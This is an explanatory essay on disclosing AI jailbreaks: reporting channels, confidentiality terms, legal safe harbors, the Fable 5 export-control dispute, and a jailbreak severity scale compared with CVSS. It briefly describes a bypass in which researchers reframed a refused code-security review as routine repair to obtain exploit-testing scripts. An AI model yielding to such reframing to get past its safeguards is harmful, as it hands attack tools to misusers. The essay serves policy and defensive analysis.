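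The deadline has no legal force, but it means a maker can no longer keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. The researcher also keeps the right to publish at any time, so CERT/CC can't suppress a report by declining it.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to disclose

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a reporting system of the same name, defines an AI flaw in much the same way, but includes violations of any policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This wider definition covers jailbreaks but makes it harder to decide what is worth reporting. The booking website either shows a stranger's tickets or it doesn't. A chatbot that gives away a film's ending once in two hundred tries, or only drops a broad hint, has violated the cinema's policy to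 some degree, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that matters.

It is also harder to tell when a company has repaired a jailbreak. The booking company's engineers can repeat the customer's steps and check that the tickets no longer appear, but a blocked jailbreak may still work in a slightly altered form. An embargo that lasts "until the repair" therefore has no obvious end. For an open-weight model, it might never end, because nobody can repair the downloaded copies.

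Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that machine learning needs its own disclosure process because people still report its harms in a largely ad hoc way.

Reporting is also harder when a jailbreak works on many companies' models. Researchers have repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report such flaws, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems let people report anonymously. There was little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

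The parties then have to agree on a publication date. If n parties all deal with each other directly, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 78 for one researcher and twelve companies. A coordinator reduces this to 13 connections, one for each party.

Even with a coordinator, more parties mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each company has an independent 1% chance of leaking the jailbreak in any month. The chance that at least one of n companies leaks it within t months is

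1 − 0.99ⁿᵗ.

For a two-month embargo, this is 2% with one company and 21% with twelve. The companies will also work at different speeds, so publishing when the fastest has finished would help misusers attack the slowest.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to adapt software disclosure to these problems. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

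To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also meaningfully help malicious people cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible fix must exist. The category includes ordinary software flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that open up dangerous cyber or biological abilities. Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before the public. It then publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. If the weakness probably affects other developers' models, Transluce may warn them too.

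For behavioural flaws such as flattery of users, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people with mental-health problems, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just stop people from choosing a safer product.

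Suppose that on 1 March Transluce finds a universal jailbreak that gets a company's chatbot to help with cyberattacks, and that the jailbreak also seems to work on a rival's model. The company can train a classifier to block it. The jailbreak is a security vulnerability, so Transluce would tell the company and might also tell the rival. If it told the company that day, it would normally publish by 30 April. One of the policy's exceptions would let it leave out a working prompt, because it can withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good. Another lets it keep some attack prompts even from the company, so that it can later test whether the company has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the examples it received.

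Suppose a chatbot tells every amateur screenwriter that their script is ready for Hollywood. If the company knows of no specific fix, a waiting period would achieve little. Misusers gain almost nothing from learning of the flaw, while screenwriters might avoid an expensive mistake, so Transluce could reasonably publish at once. If the cause were one badly worded instruction that the company could correct in an afternoon, giving the company a few days' notice would make more sense.

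Transluce's policy is less clear about a dangerous jailbreak that nobody can fix. It lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a vulnerability requires a feasible fix. On a strict reading, a universal jailbreak without a feasible fix would count as a behavioural flaw, and the model's developer could no longer expect a warning before publication. The exception for hazardous information would probably keep the details private, especially for open-weight models, which Transluce mentions in this context. It would still be simpler to choose whom to warn based on severity, and how long to wait based on the prospects for a fix.

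Two more exceptions depend on how the developer behaves. Transluce may publish without first warning the developer if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor (a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith), or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. A developer that gives Transluce privileged access may also require confidentiality terms that override the policy, so an evaluator may have to give up some freedom to publish in return for closer access to a model.

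### What the companies offer

A researcher with a disclosure policy still needs a company that will accept the report. In their August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that several companies have no official route for reporting jailbreaks, that existing routes usually require permanent confidentiality, and that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, by rules researchers can't see. The table shows the main channels they discuss and two public ones from the companies' own pages.

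| Channel | Who can report | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic's biology form | Anyone | Universal jailbreaks only |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Anyone | No payment, and publication timed with Anthropic |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, with a confidentiality agreement |
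| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | No jailbreaks without demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
| Google's in-product reports | Any user | Reports on single answers, with no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No stated process |
| Meta | Nobody | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme |

The complaint about confidentiality is accurate. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* bans participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks. Without the company's consent, they may say only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required confidentiality for "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, but still required a signed confidentiality agreement.

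The complaint about grading is also fair, at least for Anthropic's bounty. The company pays on a sliding scale set by an internal rubric and decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to count.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offers a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. In the May 2026 policy for its general bounty, Anthropic also gave an email address for jailbreaks, although it excluded them from the bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. But the page with the form sets no deadline for a reply and no date after which the researcher may publish, so someone who uses it to deliver a warning can't expect the rest of the disclosure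 process to follow.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a newer public channel, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks of abuse and harm that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, it excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information, which is a sensible way to keep out trivial reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, flaws outside the listed categories may qualify case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation condition is more awkward, because a serious jailbreak with no discrete fix might fail it.

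Google deliberately excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme. It defines four categories of prompt attack, and Longpre and colleagues found that the programme accepts three and sends content violations elsewhere. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, but neither let them describe a method of attack rather than a particular answer.

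Google's reason is a good argument against a strict 45-day deadline, and perhaps against paying for every variation on a known trick, but not against having an inbox that reaches the right team. CERT/CC already extends its deadline when a repair requires difficult changes, and engineers facing a long repair have more reason to want an early report.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports of "model issues" to the email address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may help explain such silence. If a company acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak and then fails to fix it, someone harmed later could use the record to show negligence. They note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, before backing away from it. OpenAI's support for the bill is evidence that AI companies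 worry about liability, but not that any of them has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

### How long should a jailbreak stay secret?

The case for lasting secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. If a jailbreak draws out instructions for a biological weapon, those instructions stay dangerous after the company has repaired its model. Details of the safety classifiers or the test questions would help the next attacker. A jailbreak considered resolved may also work again after a small change, or may still work on another company's model.

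Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that participants should keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but object that the agreements cover much more. A participant may be barred from telling the public that a universal jailbreak existed, even years after its repair. It is also unclear whether the participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Keeping the jailbreak secret from that company is hard to defend, because it may still work on the company's model.

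Anthropic is less restrictive about ordinary security flaws. Under its public bounty policy, it supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) goes further and asks researchers to report separately to every affected AI service. However, researchers in the public bounty must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish, and the bounty policy sets no deadline for giving it. When Anthropic's own tools find flaws in other people's software, the company aims to follow the industry's disclosure norms.

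Strict terms may also drive away skilled testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement "a lot to ask". A handful of comments can't show how many people stay away for this reason, but Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

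Many jailbreakers avoid the agreements by posting their findings on the social network X. Others withhold their findings, as Pliny, a jailbreaker known for publishing jailbreaks, did in July 2026 with a claimed universal jailbreak. Withholding a prompt keeps it from people who would misuse it, but it leads to a repair only if the developer gets the details, and other people can't check a claim about a jailbreak they haven't seen.

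### Proposed remedies

Companies could make some of the changes Barton-Cooper and Gleave want just by rewriting their terms. Participants would keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies at any time. Each company would publish its grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and would ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics.

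Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 already has several of these features. It requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic has also published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The programme shows that the company can run an open channel, though cyber jailbreaks may be easier to discuss publicly than biological ones.

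Companies can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This could spare a researcher from filing the same report several times, but outsiders can't tell how much the members share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on this. A jailbreak may also work on models from companies outside the Forum.

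Their more ambitious proposal is a third-party clearing house that would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would check who submits reports, grade the reports by a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish and pay a reward from a fund the companies supply. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them, which would give companies a reason to act quickly even when the jailbreak stays secret.

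FLARE-AI, a system built by Longpre and colleagues, helps researchers report flaws. The person reporting first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They then fill in between six and thirty fields, depending on how much detail they want to give. FLARE-AI produces a standard, machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it. The person can download the report and send it themselves, or have the system send it.

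One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says its experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The university also says recent US federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearing house, in which FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could play a part.

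FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It doesn't grade jailbreaks, pay rewards or set deadlines, so it depends on CERT/CC or some new body for coordination. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and security researchers tried early versions by filing reports on real flaws. This helped the team remove confusing questions, but they haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

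They also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. A clearing house that grades jailbreaks and tracks their repair could hardly avoid storing them, so it would need much stronger security than a reporting form.

Evaluators are also setting standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires independent evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find, and Transluce designed its policy to comply. This lets developers know what to expect from an evaluator but doesn't oblige them to reply.

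### The legal risks of testing

A researcher who follows a careful disclosure policy can still lose an account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes these risks, mainly under US law.

The most immediate risk comes from terms of service, in which leading AI companies forbid users to bypass safeguards. Companies may close the accounts of those who do. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarized existing work. Replacing accounts without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars, and a ban may also stop a researcher's other projects. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the people involved,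 so it is hard to tell how common suspensions were.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have, and many violations can also be crimes. How the law applies to someone with a valid account who types an unusual prompt is complicated. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue. The policy also defines such research as work on security flaws, which may not cover testing whether a chatbot will produce hate speech.

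Researchers face a different risk under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company might argue that a safeguard is such a measure. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it. The Office reasoned that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' difficulties, because these came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from Section 1201. That reasoning suggests that the copyright risk is smaller, but companies can still ban researchers.

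Longpre and colleagues don't cite a case in which an AI company sued a safety researcher. Their closest example is OpenAI's defence against a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, in which the company argued that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking. A cautious university lawyer might well take notice of that argument, even though OpenAI made it against a newspaper.

Some testing is legally risky even if the company approves of it. In some places, knowingly prompting a model to produce certain material is a crime, even for red-teaming. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even as evidence of a flaw, so FLARE-AI doesn't accept it and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

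### Safe harbors

In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers under hacking or copyright law, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their work. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize their accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

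Misusers may claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do rather than who they are, so someone who breaks the disclosure rules loses it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine a person's conduct afterwards. It works less well for account bans, which are supposed to stop harm before it happens, because a misuser who already has the dangerous answer doesn't need to appeal.

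Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through the researchers' accounts. For tests involving biological and chemical weapons, this seems safer than letting researchers appeal after a ban. But it could exclude the many capable jailbreakers who don't belong to an institution, even though the proposal was partly meant to help people without connections. For less dangerous topics, allowing appeals would exclude fewer people.

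A wider group followed this in 2025 with a call for standard flaw reports, more disclosure programmes, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) compares the idea to "white-hat" hacking, in which people break into systems to help secure them. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for Anthropic and others, supported the call (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*).

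Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues had criticized similar wording two years earlier, because a company that alone decides who acted in good faith can withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it dislikes. The promise covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close a researcher's account. Since jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope, a researcher who emails one to Anthropic can't be sure the promise applies.

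HackerOne's records have a field for whether a programme offers an AI safe harbor. The field is blank for Anthropic's public bounty and for an older disclosure programme that Anthropic has closed to new reports. A blank field is weak evidence that a programme lacks this protection, because HackerOne's field for its standard safe harbor is also blank for the public bounty, even though Anthropic's policy contains its own safe harbor.

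A safe harbor also binds only the company that offers it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one model and wants to know whom else to warn may have to test it on other companies' models, and would need a safe harbor from each company.

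## How serious is a jailbreak, and who decides?

A company that receives a jailbreak report has to decide how urgently to act on it, and the researcher who sent it, or a government, may disagree. In June 2026, such a disagreement took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. The US government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor, and there was no agreed scale for comparing their judgements. Anthropic published a draft scale within days of the model's return.

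### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model and had let only a handful of organizations use it. The government therefore had good reason to care about any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

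Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had attacked the models for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK institute did find a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an essay from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

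Amazon's researchers then found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, once, to write exploit code. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a source close to the White House said Amazon had told the government about the bypass. Amazon didn't confirm this.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS says the US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

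On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### Three accounts of one report

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that since Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, a way to operate it could hardly be anything but serious.

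In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, by contrast, Anthropic wrote that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code for exploiting one of them.

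Katie Moussouris, the critic of confidentiality agreements in bug bounties, read the Amazon report and concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work. According to her description, quoted in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026), the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, they presented the job as routine repair. They then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

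All of these people had something at stake, and they did not all have the same evidence.

| Party | Knowledge of the report | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The administration | Sacks relied on conversations with people inside and outside government | National security, and a separate legal dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons |
| Amazon | Its researchers did the work | Billions invested in Anthropic, which also buys its cloud services |
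| Anthropic | Reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive | Getting its best public model back on sale |
| Moussouris | Read the report | Runs a company that helps others manage software vulnerabilities |

The flyingpenguin blog post *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* says that the officials who ordered the shutdown had not read the report, and that Moussouris was apparently the only person outside the agencies who had. The second claim can't be literally true, since Amazon's researchers wrote the report and Anthropic appears to have seen it. But very few independent people could check what either side said about it.

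Other cybersecurity experts also objected. CyberScoop reports that dozens signed an open letter calling for the model's return. Moussouris explains that the letter asked the Secretary of Commerce to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. Many of the signers presumably wanted to use Fable 5 in their own work, which gives them a stake in the outcome but also makes them good judges of what defenders need.

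Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the government had acted for objective security reasons, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes. The government may also have had a motive that had little to do with the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reports that the news outlet Semafor cited a person who said the White House partly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

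The two sides' main claims could both be true. Sacks complained that Anthropic refused to act, and Anthropic argued that the flaw didn't justify a recall. Anthropic didn't say in either of its posts whether Amodei had refused a request to fix the flaw. The company did produce a fix in about two weeks, though the fix also interfered with some harmless requests.

Anthropic had a point about consistency. In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and the model was still publicly available in June. OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak by then, and a universal jailbreak of a weaker model can be less dangerous than a narrow one of a stronger model. But a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would leave few models on the market. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts a 2026 proof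 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The exploit code is harder to dismiss as routine. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list that includes "exploit development" as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block. A script that checks a repair by trying to exploit the flaw is useful to a defender, but an attacker can run it against a computer that nobody has repaired. Moussouris described the script's purpose, while the government worried about its other uses. Because the script has both uses, neither account settles how serious the jailbreak was, which depends on what an attacker could already do without it.

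### How to measure uplift

Uplift is what a misuser can do with a tool beyond what other available tools already allow. One simple way to express it is

uplift = success rate with the jailbroken model − success rate with the best alternative.

Suppose an attacker can break into 10 of 100 test systems with ordinary scanning software, 30 with a public AI model that needs no jailbreak, and 32 with a jailbroken model. The jailbreak's uplift is 22 percentage points over the scanning software but only 2 over the public model. Someone who wants the jailbreak to look serious will prefer the first comparison, and the jailbroken model's maker will prefer the second.

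Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with everything widely available, including weaker AI models. This is sensible for judging how much difference fixing one jailbreak would make, because someone who can't misuse Fable 5 will use something else.

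But this baseline can hide a risk that several models share. Suppose two companies' models can each break into 50 of the 100 systems once jailbroken, and nothing else can break into more than 30. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an available tool, each can say that its own jailbreak provides no uplift. Yet if both companies repaired their models, attackers could break into only 30 systems instead of 50. This situation is realistic, since two of the four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* were cheap to jailbreak. A fair assessment would therefore also cover what would happen if every affected company repaired its model.

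A test of uplift must also be hard enough. If every flaw in the test code is simple, a small model and a large one will both find all of them, whether or not the jailbreak unlocked the large model's full ability. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. This is strong evidence that the demonstration provided no uplift, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do on harder code. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither of its posts on the case describes such a test.

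Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. A jailbreak might let a beginner carry out an attack that any expert could manage, but save an expert no time. Defenders get uplift from the same abilities. In a February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum says companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they decide which safeguards are sufficient.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

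Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale's five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor begins by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
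|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that other tools can't already do | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
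| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The capability axis concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to reproduce and still give a professional hacker something new. Unreliable output lowers the capability score, because an attacker still needs expertise to pick out the few correct answers.

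If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may then raise that level but not lower it. The reasons Anthropic lists for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response on its own, a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and one that becomes worse when combined with other known flaws.

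Treating an unfixable jailbreak as more serious makes sense and avoids the difficulty in Transluce's disclosure policy, which defines a security vulnerability partly by whether a feasible fix exists.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces the kind of database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

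### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic's most useful example concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that many applications use to record their activity. Attackers could use the flaw to steal data, install ransomware or take control of a machine. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, and Log4j's developers released a fix in December.

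Suppose someone had jailbroken a language model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been high, because an attacker would have gained a way into a large share of the world's computers. If someone jailbreaks a current model and gets it to find the same flaw in the same code, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The assessor then rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without assessing anything further.

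The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the available alternatives have changed. An assessor therefore needs to date a severity level and name the tools used for comparison. Without that information, someone who reads "CJS-0" can't tell whether the model is safe or whether attackers have other ways to do the same damage.

On this scale, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would rate as informational if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report, because the capability gain would be zero. Sacks would presumably dispute that the gain was zero. The scale would have reduced their disagreement to a question that someone could test, though it would not have resolved it.

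The zero-gain rule makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is less urgent. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the incident, and the scale supports the company's own view of what happened, so there is good reason for someone else to check the comparison.

### What happens when a researcher publishes?

Discoverability gets the top score once a jailbreak is public, and can be zero while a trusted researcher keeps it secret. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4 and a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, or 8 in total. When the researcher publishes it, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 12.

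This describes the immediate danger reasonably well, because more people can misuse a public jailbreak than a secret one, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a company should act on a private report. If the researcher plans to publish in 60 days, the company needs a repair ready by then, so it should plan for the score of 12. A company that used the current score might give the report low priority because the researcher had responsibly kept the jailbreak private.

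Scoring a jailbreak low because it is secret also assumes that nobody else knows the technique. This may be wrong if other people are searching with similar AI models, as happened when several groups reported the same software flaw during a single embargo. Even if a company trusts a researcher to keep a jailbreak secret, it may not know whether a criminal has found it independently.

### What can a total hide?

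Adding up scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. On the same invented scale, suppose one jailbreak gets a model to find a devastating flaw in a single widely used program, but takes great skill to reproduce. It scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 5. Another helps with several routine attacks slightly better than existing tools do. It scores 1, 2, 1 and 1, which also adds up to 5. Most people would want the company to deal with the first jailbreak before the second.

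There is a mathematical defence of adding the scores. If each extra point on an axis multiplies the danger by the same factor k, then

danger ∝ k^(capability + breadth + ease + discoverability),

so adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying risks. With k = 3, a total of 5 corresponds to 3⁵, or 243 times the danger of a total of 0. This fits Anthropic's description of its levels as exponential. But it works only if a point means the same thing on every axis, and there is no obvious reason why one more point for breadth should be exactly as bad as one more for capability gain.

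Assessors can raise a jailbreak's severity level, and Anthropic lists a single severe output as a reason to do so. This addresses the example of the devastating flaw. However, the result then depends on the assessor's judgement in the cases where the total score is most misleading, and an assessor who didn't want to raise the level could leave it unchanged.

The ban on lowering a level is also weaker than it looks. It stops a company from calculating a high level and then giving reasons to lower it, but the company still chooses the four scores. The most important choice is between 0 and 1 for capability gain, because a zero ends the assessment whatever the other scores are. A company could honestly reach zero just by choosing a generous list of alternative tools.

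### Lessons from CVSS

Security specialists have had similar arguments about software flaws for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model, rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the association that owns CVSS, divides the measurements into three groups. The base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time, the temporal group those that change, and the environmental group those that depend on a particular user's circumstances.

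The Log4Shell flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10, although a patch has existed since 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today ranks at the bottom of Anthropic's CJS scale. The ratings differ because CVSS measures how bad the flaw is for a computer that still has it, while CJS measures how much a jailbroken model helps someone find or use it.

The main complaint about CVSS is that people use its base score to decide what to repair first. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that this score measures severity rather than risk. A severe flaw that nobody exploits may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals use every day. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS in its repair rules for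 federal agencies with a system that helps an organization decide what to do rather than giving it a number.

Another alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. According to the newsletter, an organization using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. EPSS has the opposite weakness to a severity score, since it doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do to a particular organization.

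Anthropic's draft avoids part of this problem by measuring how easily attackers can obtain and use a jailbreak. But it combines those measurements with the capability gain in a single total, whereas CVSS keeps qualities that change over time in a separate group. It would be clearer to report what the jailbreak gives an attacker separately from how soon attackers are likely to use it. A company could then see that a secret jailbreak with a large capability gain is dangerous but not yet widely available.

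CVSS requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the individual ratings behind it, so that others can see how the assessor reached the result. If companies did the same for jailbreaks, readers could tell whether a total of 5 included a 4 for capability gain. Other researchers could also dispute a particular rating instead of arguing about whether a jailbreak is "serious".

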